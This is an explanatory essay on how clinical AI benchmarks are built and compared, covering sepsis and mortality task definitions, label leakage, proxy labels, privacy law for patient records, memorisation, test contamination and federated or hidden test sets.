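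In half of the experiments, the rebuilt patient group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients and the team found 21,969. Only three of the 28 papers came with code, and many left out basic details, such as the minimum length of stay or whether a second stay by the same patient counted. Other descriptions were ambiguous. For example, "medical intensive care patients" can mean patients in a medical unit's beds or patients under a medical team's care, and some of that team's patients may be in another unit's beds. One of the closest matches (10,696 patients against 10,066) was for a study whose methods also appeared in a PhD thesis, where the author had room to explain them.

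Gradient boosting did at least as well as the best published model in 82% of cases, and logistic regression in 64%. Johnson and colleagues warn that the comparison is confounded because the patients weren't the same, so it doesn't establish that the more complicated models added little. In one study from their tables, the task was to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. In the published group 3.7% of patients died, but in the rebuilt group 16.4% did, probably because the original researchers had excluded, without reporting it, patients who died in hospital. These patients usually look very ill by the end of their stay, so the rebuilt task was easier. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.96 on it, compared with 0.86 in the original paper.

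The task definition also seems to explain a difference in scores on the MIMIC-III benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues. Gradient boosting scored 0.94 on the rebuilt group of 45,493 stays, compared with a published 0.86. The published mortality task left out stays shorter than 48 hours, but the rebuilt group apparently kept them, including those of patients who died on the first day.

Four of the experiments allow a fairer comparison because they used the same 4,000 patients from the 2012 public competition. The published models had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.86. Gradient boosting (0.846) beat three of them, one by less than 0.001, and logistic regression (0.827) beat only one. Four experiments are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the simple models did well partly because some patient groups were easier.

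### When sepsis begins

A death at least has a date. Hospital records don't reliably show who had sepsis or when it started, so researchers have to infer both. Most recent studies use Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016 that requires an infection and organ damage resulting from it. A common way to apply it to records has two conditions:

- **Suspected infection.** Staff gave antibiotics and took a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. The suspicion dates from the earlier of the two.
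- **Organ failure.** The patient's SOFA score, which adds up points for problems in six organ systems, rises by at least two around the time of the suspicion.

Sepsis-3 doesn't specify when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that published studies use the time of organ failure, the time of suspected infection, or the earlier of the two.

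Suppose a patient enters intensive care at 05:00, gets antibiotics at 08:00, has blood cultures taken at 10:00 and develops organ failure at 14:00. The suspicion of infection dates from 08:00. Studies often exclude patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, because they probably already had it when they arrived. Whether this patient is in the study then depends on the definition of onset:

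| Sepsis begins at | Onset | Time since admission | Included in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 14:00 | 9 hours | Yes |
| Suspected infection | 08:00 | 3 hours | No |
| The earlier of the two | 08:00 | 3 hours | No |

The definition also affects which warnings count as useful. Under the organ failure definition, a model meant to predict sepsis six hours ahead gets credit for an alarm at 08:00, even though a doctor started antibiotics at that time.

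Cohen and colleagues tested how much this matters on MIMIC-III, where they found between 867 and 2,178 stays with sepsis, depending on the definition. They trained three types of model to predict every hour whether sepsis would begin within the next six hours, and measured the AUROC:

| Sepsis begins at | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
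| Organ failure | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| The earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Changing the definition changed a model's AUROC by up to 0.06, while changing the model changed it by 0.01 to 0.05. The models ranked in the same order under all three definitions, but the worst model under the suspected infection definition (0.844) scored higher than the best one under the "earlier of the two" definition (0.829). If each result had appeared in a separate paper, a reader could easily have picked the wrong model.

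Much of the difference in scores between definitions came from the four-hour exclusion, which removes more patients under some definitions than others. To isolate its effect, the team retrained the models with the strictest exclusions applied to every definition. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring definitions fell from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the survival model. For the decision trees, which were the best model, it fell only from 0.040 to 0.022, so more than half of their gap had another cause, presumably the onset time itself.

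The SOFA score had to rise within a set number of hours around the time infection was suspected. Changing that window altered the number of patients considerably but hardly affected the model scores. Counting non-blood cultures as well as blood cultures lowered every model score by 0.01 to 0.04.

Models scored highest when the onset of sepsis was defined as the time of suspected infection, but Cohen and colleagues consider organ failure the most clinically meaningful onset, because sepsis is by definition an infection that damages organs.

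Patients without sepsis have no onset, so researchers also have to decide where to end these patients' records. The Berlin study described earlier, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tried pairing each of them at random with a sepsis patient and cutting the record off at the hour when that patient's sepsis began.

### Five definitions, five groups of patients

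Sepsis-3 is one of several definitions in use. Sepsis-1, from the early 1990s, requires signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, together with an infection. The US Medicare programme uses the SEP-1 definition to judge the quality of hospitals' care. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses another, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis nationally. Researchers can also identify sepsis from billing codes.

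*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied all five to the same 286,759 stays by adult, non-surgical patients at one hospital in St. Louis:

| Definition | Stays with sepsis | Hours from admission to onset | Died in hospital | Had a billing code for sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 2.9 | 13.6% | 37.4% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 18.8% | 40.1% |
| Billing codes | 7.2% | Not available | 20.4% | All |
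| SEP-1 (Medicare) | 4.8% | 7.6 | 22.5% | 48.5% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC) | 4.4% | 4.6 | 24.1% | 54.5% |

Narrower definitions of sepsis identify sicker patients, but they also include some patients whom broader definitions miss. Sepsis-3 identified 21,550 stays and the CDC's definition identified 12,494, but only 7,763 stays met both, so more than a third of the CDC's cases don't meet Sepsis-3. Billing codes and Sepsis-3 produced groups of almost the same size, although only 40% of the Sepsis-3 patients had a sepsis code. Two studies could therefore report the same share of sepsis patients while studying mostly different people.

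At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues compared the stored predictions of a single model, the second version of Epic's sepsis model, with three of these definitions. The patients and predictions were the same each time:

| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
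| Typical warning time | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The hospital group had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but the model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Its precision-recall score was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 for the CDC's definition to 0.84 for SEP-1. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. Differences in labels also explain part of the gap, described earlier, between Epic's figures for its first model and the 2021 Michigan validation.

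A 2026 meta-analysis, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, found that, across many models, studies that used billing codes as the correct answer tended to report higher AUROCs than studies that used Sepsis-3. The review treats the two definitions as different prediction targets. Billing codes mostly reflect cases that clinicians later confirmed, while Sepsis-3 relies on earlier physiological signs, which makes the task harder. On this reading, a lower score under Sepsis-3 isn't evidence of a worse model.

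### When the inputs contain the answer

A task definition also has to specify which data the model may use. Label leakage happens when the inputs contain information about the outcome that nobody would have at prediction time. Diagnosis codes are a common source, because hospitals finalise them after discharge.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained stomach pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record shows only stomach pain. If a model is given the final codes, its input includes the cardiac arrest, and it "predicts" a death that has in effect already happened.

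To find out how much such codes can inflate a score, the team trained three standard models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 2% ended in death. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used far more of the record. The codes that most raised the predicted risk included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

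One of the subtler signals was a superficial injury to the cornea, which was among the 20 most important codes for one model. The injury hardly affects a patient's chance of survival, but Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

MIMIC's documentation warns researchers not to use the codes this way, but the team found this use in 37 of 92 studies (40%) that predicted an outcome within the same admission, all of them among the most cited work on MIMIC. This figure doesn't measure how much each study's score rose. The review counted all such studies equally, though one that used only long-standing conditions, such as diabetes, would have much less leakage than one that included cardiac arrest.

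One way to keep later information out of a prediction task is to fix the prediction time first, then allow only data that the record system had already stored by then. Other timestamps can be misleading. For example, American hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add the mark after they have assigned the codes. MIMIC has no storage times for diagnoses, so the safest option there is to use codes from earlier admissions.

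Leakage can also come from other parts of the record. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) argued that leakage had inflated the very high AUROC of a published model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure within a year. In a task like that, a prescription for a blood pressure drug would be enough to reveal the diagnosis before anyone coded it.

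In sepsis prediction, a doctor's test orders can reveal the diagnosis a model is supposed to predict. Dutta and colleagues rescored Epic's model using only predictions made before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, and its AUROC for Sepsis-3 didn't fall. When they used only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The precision-recall score rose at the same time, which suggests the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so this leakage may explain only part of the drop.

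### When the label stands in for something else

A label that is free of leakage and easy to compute can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often use a proxy, something in the records that stands in for what they want to know. Several labels in earlier sections are proxies, including death within 24 hours as a proxy for deterioration and a billing code as a proxy for a disease.

The best-known example of a harmful proxy comes from software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm of this type that affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

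Sicker patients often cost more, but cost also depends on access to care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily get to a clinic and costs $5,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly would rank the first patient as much needier, and a benchmark that uses cost as the correct answer would give that model a perfect score.

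Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern between racial groups. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because access to care was unequal. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting the same label more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the error was in the label.

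### Rankings change less than scores

Pollet and McDermott tested whether experts must define every task before researchers can learn anything from a benchmark. They checked whether the choice of task changes which algorithm performs best. In each comparison, they ran all 12 algorithms on the same task and the same patients. Seven trained only on that task, while the other five first learned general patterns from the records, as foundation models do.

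The databases were MIMIC-IV and NWICU, an intensive care database from Northwestern in Chicago. The ten clinical tasks for each database cover outcomes such as organ damage, abnormal blood results and death. A program also generated ten random tasks for each database. It picked an event code and a period of time, and the task was to predict whether that code would appear in a patient's record within that period. The program kept a task only if there were at least 150 examples of each answer, but no clinician had to judge whether the question made sense.

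The study ranked twelve algorithms by average AUROC in four settings, using clinical and random tasks on each of two databases. Between any two settings, the same algorithm came out ahead in 76% to 92% of the 66 possible pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On MIMIC-IV, the random and clinical tasks agreed on 91% of the pairs.

MEDS-Tab-large, which applies gradient boosting to a very detailed summary of the record, came first in all four settings, and the same three algorithms always took the last three places. The order varied more in the middle. These results are consistent with those of Cohen and colleagues, whose three models kept their order while their scores changed with the definition of sepsis.

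The study also shows a limit to the success of simple models in the mortality experiments. One of the 12 algorithms, the gradient boosting model from Johnson and colleagues, uses a modest list of inputs chosen for their clinical relevance. It did substantially worse than MEDS-Tab-large, which uses the same type of model but almost six million inputs on MIMIC-IV. The recent neural networks also beat it.

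An algorithm with a better average score can still be worse on a single task. On individual clinical tasks, 15.2% of the comparisons between algorithms on MIMIC-IV and 16.7% on NWICU went against the average ranking, compared with 8.3% and 10.9% on random tasks. A hospital that used average scores to choose between two algorithms for one clinical purpose would therefore pick the weaker one about one time in six.

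Some of these reversals are probably noise. A reversal counts even if the two algorithms are almost tied, and the clinical tasks could have as few as 40 patients with the outcome, which makes their AUROCs less precise. But noise can't explain all of the reversals, because the rankings on the six clinical tasks that the two databases share were more alike than the rankings on unrelated tasks. Some algorithms seem to suit some medical questions better.

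One possible reason is how far ahead each task predicts. BEHRT mainly uses diagnoses, which change slowly, so it should do relatively better on predictions further into the future. On MIMIC-IV, its relative performance correlated strongly with the time span (0.8). There was no such pattern on NWICU, so this explanation is tentative.

The evidence has several limits. Both databases come from American hospitals and mainly cover intensive care, so the rankings might differ in general practice. The study measured only the AUROC, and the ranking by calibration may be less stable, as it was in FoMoH. Each setting had only ten tasks, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to measure chance variation. The AI agents that rebuilt the algorithms could have introduced errors. The two algorithms that usually led the ranking come from the MEDS project, which McDermott leads. The team gave every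 algorithm the same amount of attention to reduce bias, but older ones had to use a format they weren't designed for.

### Which uses need careful definitions

How carefully a task must be defined depends on what the result is for. To test whether a new training method is generally better than an old one, researchers can use almost any reasonable set of tasks, as long as every method runs on the same ones. Pollet and McDermott suggest using random tasks as a low-effort first screening and reserving clinical tasks for finding out where a method fails. Even then, researchers have to prevent leakage, or the method that best exploits leaked information will win.

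Scores from different papers are comparable only if the task definitions match in every detail, including exclusions that seem minor, such as the four-hour rule in sepsis studies. A description in words isn't enough to ensure this, as the rebuilt mortality studies show. Both Johnson and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their code. Task files such as those of ACES serve the same purpose.

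A hospital that wants an algorithm for one condition should compare candidates on that condition. Before using the model on patients, it also has to ask clinicians whether the label measures what they care about, whether every input is available in time, and whether a warning would come early enough to change treatment. A stable ranking doesn't settle these questions, because the same algorithm could keep ranking first even if all 12 had learned to predict cost instead of illness.

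### Whether AI agents can apply the definitions

Turning a clinical definition into a program that runs on raw records takes skilled work, and for a shared benchmark this work must be repeated at every hospital. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that write code can take it over.

The benchmark has 28 tasks, 26 on MIMIC-IV and two on eICU. They include computing SOFA scores, staging kidney injury and finding patients who meet Sepsis-3. The agent gets an instruction and a copy of the database without the finished answers. It must write a program and return a table, which software compares with a hidden reference table. In half of the runs, the agent also gets a written guide that explains the clinical rules, time windows and treatment of missing values, and lists the relevant item numbers in the database. Two clinicians reviewed each guide.

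OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 tried each of the 28 tasks five times with the guide and five times without it. They passed every check in 25 of 280 runs (9%) with the guide and 13 of 280 (5%) without it. The guide raised partial credit more, by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Partial credit is roughly the share of values that match the reference, and it improved on 26 of the 28 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 gained a similar 0.120. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than all four and would probably do better.

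The agents could mostly find their way around the database, but they needed to be given a complete definition of the task. On eight of the tasks, the team also tried a plain statement of the clinical rules, without any information about where MIMIC keeps its data. This raised partial credit by 0.162, and the full guide added only another 0.024, too little to distinguish from chance. On ten tasks, a guide written for a different task didn't help.

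The pass rate is low partly because the test is strict. A run fails if a single column has too many mismatches with the reference tables. Those tables come from public code that many researchers use but nobody has clinically validated. The reviewing clinicians pointed out that this code treats a missing organ measurement as normal when computing a SOFA score. It also counts so many types of culture that it may find suspected infections where there were none. An agent that handled these cases more sensibly would lose points for not matching the tables.

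However, MIMIC is an unusually easy dataset for such a test, because the public code for it may have been in the models' training data. A community hospital that uses local codes has no published code that a model could have been trained on, so its clinicians would have to write out the full definition and check the charts of a sample of the patients it selects.

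## Whether patient records can be used for testing without exposing patients

Researchers could settle many disputes over codes, units and definitions by looking at each other's records, but hospitals can seldom show them to outsiders. Anyone who builds a benchmark from real patient records therefore has to decide how widely to release it. An open test set lets others check the labels and recompute the scores, but a stranger might recognise a patient in it, and AI companies may collect it from the web and train models on it. A closed test set avoids both problems, but outsiders have to trust the builder's results.

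### What American law requires

The main American rule comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which limits what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with health information that identifies a patient. The limits no longer apply once the information is de-identified, and HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to do this.

Under the first method, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and all parts of a date except the year. Ages of 90 and over become a single category. The first three digits of a postcode can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify a patient from what is left.

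Under the second route, Expert Determination, a qualified statistician examines the data and documents why the risk is very small that the expected recipient could identify anyone. This lets a hospital keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates, if the statistician judges them safe. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains under both routes and that de-identified data may be less useful.

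### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a different test. Data falls outside the law only if nobody can identify the person by means they are "reasonably likely" to use (VeraSafe, *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*). Replacing names with code numbers, which the law calls pseudonymisation, is usually not enough, because whoever holds the key can reverse it.

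The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 2025) clarified that pseudonymised data might not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. In that case, which concerned a failed Spanish bank, an EU agency had sent shareholders' comments to the firm Deloitte with the names replaced. The agency still had to tell the shareholders who would receive their comments, because it could identify them itself.

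*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, discusses when coded hospital records count as personal data. If a hospital sends the records to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data in the institute's hands depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients. If a company only analyses the records on the hospital's behalf, the test is whether the hospital can identify the patients, which it usually can.

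Under the draft's three criteria, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something new about them. Data that fails any of these needs further analysis. Benchmarks need detailed records of individual patients, which are the hardest to protect. A test set posted on the open web is harder to justify as anonymous than one sent to a single institute, because the builder has to consider everyone who might download it.

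The law may still change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU has also created a legal route for researchers to use health records. The European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, but the rules on research access start later, according to European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*:

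| Date | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|
| March 2029 | Access to most types of data, including electronic health records |
| March 2031 | Access to the remaining types, such as genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the research network |

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) lists "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" among the permitted purposes for using patient records. A team applies to a national body, which has three months to decide and can take three more. The body then requests the records from the hospitals and has two months to pass them on after receiving them. The team can therefore wait up to eight months, plus the time the hospitals take. One application can cover hospitals in several countries.

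The team works on the records inside a secure computer system and can download only non-personal data, such as summary statistics. It gets pseudonymised records only if anonymous ones would not meet its needs. Applicants from outside the EU qualify if their country gives Europeans comparable access or has joined the network.

Some of these rules are poorly suited to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases, but the national body must delete a project's data within six months of the permit's expiry. Permits last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. The body can keep the instructions for rebuilding the data set, but the rebuilt version may contain different patients. People can opt out of research use at any time, which excludes their data from later permits but not from those already issued. If some groups opt out more than others, the test set will become less representative.

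### How researchers get MIMIC

The training course and signed agreement described earlier reduce the risk of patients being identified that remains after MIMIC's de-identification. Applicants to PhysioNet, the online platform that distributes the data, must also name a reference. The agreement limits the data to scientific research and requires users to report any identifying details they find. Users who publish results openly must also share their code, which should help others repeat their work.

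Approval depends on a small team, and PhysioNet warned in June that staffing changes were likely to cause significant delays (*2026 News*, 2026). The free sample of 100 patients needs no approval, but it is far too small for comparing models.

The agreement also limits which AI models researchers can test. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out sending records to ChatGPT but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, provided users opted out of human review. The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no service and strongly recommends that researchers run models on their own computers. They may use a cloud service only if they verify that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let staff read it.

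This makes it hard to test the strongest commercial models on MIMIC's notes, because their developers don't release them for local use. Researchers unsure about a service's settings have to test open models, which are some months behind the commercial ones.

The restrictions also cover data sets and models made from the records. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat these as sensitive and to share them only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. A team that writes 1,000 questions about MIMIC discharge summaries therefore can't post them on an ordinary website.

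### What de-identification costs a benchmark

Protecting patients' identities removes useful information, most clearly from dates. Safe Harbor allows the year but not the day or month, so a researcher couldn't tell that a patient received antibiotics three days after admission. MIMIC instead shifts the dates, which preserves the three-day interval but hides the real year.

The 2024 study of sepsis definitions described in the previous section needed antibiotic times, but MIMIC-III's antibiotic records are sparse before 2004. Without the real years, the team couldn't drop just the patients from 2001 to 2003. It could only tell which of two record systems a patient's data came from, so it dropped everyone recorded in the older one. That system stayed in use until 2008, so the study also lost patients from years with usable antibiotic data.

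Hiding the years also makes it hard to see how a new treatment or a change in coding rules affected a model. The rule on ages matters less, but it means a test of care for very old people can't distinguish a patient of 90 from one of 102.

Identifying details are harder to remove from free text than from a table, because names and dates can appear anywhere. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, tested software on nursing notes from the hospital that supplied MIMIC's records. It found 96.7% of the identifying details in the notes used to develop it, and an estimated 94.3% in new ones. It missed no patient names, but about a quarter of what it removed from the first set was not identifying. Software can mistake a disease named after a doctor, such as Parkinson's, for a surname, and a model can't answer a question about a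 diagnosis that has been deleted. Newer tools do better, but benchmark builders still have to balance the risk of missing identifiers against the risk of deleting medical information.

### How easily someone could recognise a patient

Most concern about re-identification starts with ordinary personal details. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) put the figure at 63%. Safe Harbor allows sex to be kept, but limits date of birth to the year and location to an area of more than 20,000 people. In the smallest such area, roughly 125 people would share a patient's sex and year of birth.

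Medical details can narrow the group again. If five blood tests each fall into one of 20 bands, there are 3.2 million possible combinations. MIMIC-IV has only about 65,000 intensive care patients, so many of them would have a unique combination. But an attacker could use this only if they already knew the patient's results. Those most likely to know them are people or organizations with another copy of the record, such as an insurer, and people who know the patient well.

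Clinical notes may reveal more about a patient's identity than tables do. *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) argues that the Safe Harbor rule suits an era of tabular records, and that language models can detect links between a patient's identity and the details the rule leaves in. In its experiments, a model could predict a patient's neighbourhood from the diagnosis alone, which makes the patient easier to identify.

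None of this shows how often anyone tries to identify patients from their records. MIMIC's users promise not to try, so ordinary research on the database is little evidence of how easy it would be.

### Whether a model can reveal its training records

Patients can also be exposed through a model trained on their records, because language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them word for word. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They checked 1,800 samples that they suspected were memorised and confirmed that 604 contained training text, some of it with names and contact details.

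Evidence from medical models is less alarming. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) inserted invented names where the real ones had been removed from MIMIC-III's notes, trained a language model on the notes, and tried to recover which patient had which condition. Simple methods of querying the model could not do this to any meaningful degree. But the model was small and not designed to write text, so the result may not hold for today's models.

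Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, designed tests that try to separate memorisation from ordinary medical prediction in models trained on coded records. A model that predicts diabetes for a patient on insulin is using general medical knowledge and reveals nothing private, but one that names a rare diagnosis from only a patient's age and two visits may have memorised the record. The risk also depends on what an attacker needs to know first, since someone who must supply a dozen dated blood results to get an answer already has most of the record.

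PhysioNet's rule on derived models is therefore reasonable, though it makes results harder to check. The same question will arise in the European Health Data Space, where a team will presumably have to show that a model trained in the secure system contains no personal data before taking it out.

### When the test is in the training data

Memorisation also damages the benchmark. Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions or their answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Model A can answer 60% of questions it hasn't seen, but it has memorised the answers to 20 of the test questions. Its expected score is 20 plus 60% of the other 80, or 68. Model B has seen none of the test questions and can answer 65%, so Model A would be expected to rank first although it is the weaker model.

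Researchers have four main ways to look for contamination:

- **Search the training data.** This is the most direct method, but usually only the developer can do it.
- **Ask the model to finish a question.** A model that reproduces the second half word for word has probably seen it. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, found no sign of this for American licensing exam questions, but the method can miss text that a model knows only loosely.
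- **Compare old and new questions.** A model can't have trained on a case published after its training ended.
- **Change the question.** If a model has learned the answer and not the medicine, a small change should confuse it.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) regularly collects new cases from online medical communities. Of the 38 models it tested, 84% did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. This is consistent with the models having seen some older cases in training, although the newer cases may also have been harder.

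Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the fourth method in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell for all six models tested, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 38 for Llama 3.3. Not all of the fall comes from memorisation, because ruling out every other option is harder than recognising the right one. The six models are also now old, but the drop is large enough to make it risky to treat a high MedQA score as a measure of medical reasoning.

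Public tests such as HealthBench become contaminated once developers collect them as training data. Signed agreements give MIMIC some protection, but only if users follow the rules on online services. A researcher who pastes test notes into a chatbot that keeps its conversations could expose patients and contaminate the test. Contamination can also affect models trained on coded records, because one team's training patients in MIMIC may be another team's test patients.

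### Sending the model to the hospitals

One way round the dilemma is to leave the records where they are and move the model. This is called federated evaluation. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe an open platform for it in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. It works roughly like this:

1. A committee defines the benchmark and supplies one program that prepares the data and another that computes the scores.
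2. Developers submit their models as packaged programs that run the same way on any suitable computer.
3. Each hospital runs the preparation program on its own records.
4. It then runs the models and the scoring program on its own computers.
5. Staff look at the scores and decide whether to send them to the platform.

The largest test was a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which 41 models ran at 32 hospitals on six continents. *Fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms with the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models generalised well on average but failed badly on some kinds of data. A test at one or two hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

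Sending a model to hospitals for testing is easier with brain scans than with hospital records, because scanners already store images in a common format and hospital records don't have one. A mix-up of glucose units, for example, would lower the model's score without causing an error message, and nobody outside the hospital could open the records to find out why. Every site therefore still has to prepare its data in the same way. MEDS, which also keeps patient data local, offers a common layout for this, but hospitals that share a format may still use different laboratory codes, as the German medication study found.

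Federated evaluation doesn't remove every privacy risk either. If a hospital reports that the model correctly predicted death for the only patient over 90 with a rare cancer, it reveals that the patient died. Hospitals can withhold results for very small groups, but these are often the groups that other benchmarks miss. Developers have their own privacy concern, since a company may not want to put its model on hundreds of hospital computers.

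### Synthetic records

Synthetic records describe patients who don't exist, so in principle they can be shared with anyone. One way to make them is with written rules, as in Synthea, a widely used open-source generator that simulates people from birth and assigns them illnesses and treatments based on medical statistics and guidelines. The other way is to train a model on real records and have it generate similar ones.

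Rule-based records can't expose a real patient, but they contain only what somebody wrote into the rules. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) checked Synthea's simulated population of Massachusetts in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*:

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date with bowel cancer screening | 63% | 77.3% |
| Died within 30 days of a flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7% |
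| High blood pressure under control | 0% | 74.5% |

A mortality benchmark built on these patients would have included about a tenth of the expected deaths in that group. Developers can add missing rules, but a model would still learn from the generator's rules rather than from what happens on a ward.

Synthetic records from a trained model are more realistic, but they bring back the privacy risk because the model can memorise real patients' records. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) attacked several generators in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* and found that the synthetic data either failed to stop an attacker from learning about real people or lost much of its usefulness. The trade-off was no better than with older methods of anonymisation. Patients with unusual records are the hardest case, because reproducing their records faithfully may expose them, while smoothing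 out the unusual details removes rare diseases from the test.

Synthetic records are still good for checking that software works. For example, a hospital could debug a MedPerf program on synthetic records before running it on real ones. But synthetic records are poor evidence about which model would do best for real patients.

### Hidden test sets

A trusted organisation can also hold test records that nobody else has seen. It publishes training examples so that teams can develop their methods, runs the programs they submit on the test records, and returns only the scores. This protects patients, prevents contamination, and tests every model on the same cases.

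PhysioNet has long run yearly competitions of this kind. In 2026, teams are predicting cognitive impairment from overnight sleep recordings. PhysioNet released an example entry and training data from several centres, and it scores the entries itself. In an unofficial first phase, it asks teams to look for faults in the data and the scoring. MedHELM takes a similar approach to its private data sets.

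Outsiders can't inspect the hidden labels, so errors in them may go unnoticed. The unofficial phase helps only with faults that show up in the training data or the scores. Teams can also learn about the test set from their scores. If a team submits 20 versions and keeps the best one, part of its lead will be luck. Limiting submissions reduces this problem, and replacing the test records from time to time reduces it further, but then scores from different years are no longer comparable.

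Commercial LLMs are harder to test safely because their developers rarely hand over the model, so the test organiser has to send each test case to the company's servers. The company then receives both the patient's record and the question, which the hidden test was meant to prevent. A contract can forbid the company to keep this data, but PhysioNet warns in its notice that promises of zero retention may fall short because of logging and temporary storage. It is safer to run the model inside a system that the hospital or the test organiser controls. This is easy with open models, but with others it depends on whether the developer allows it.
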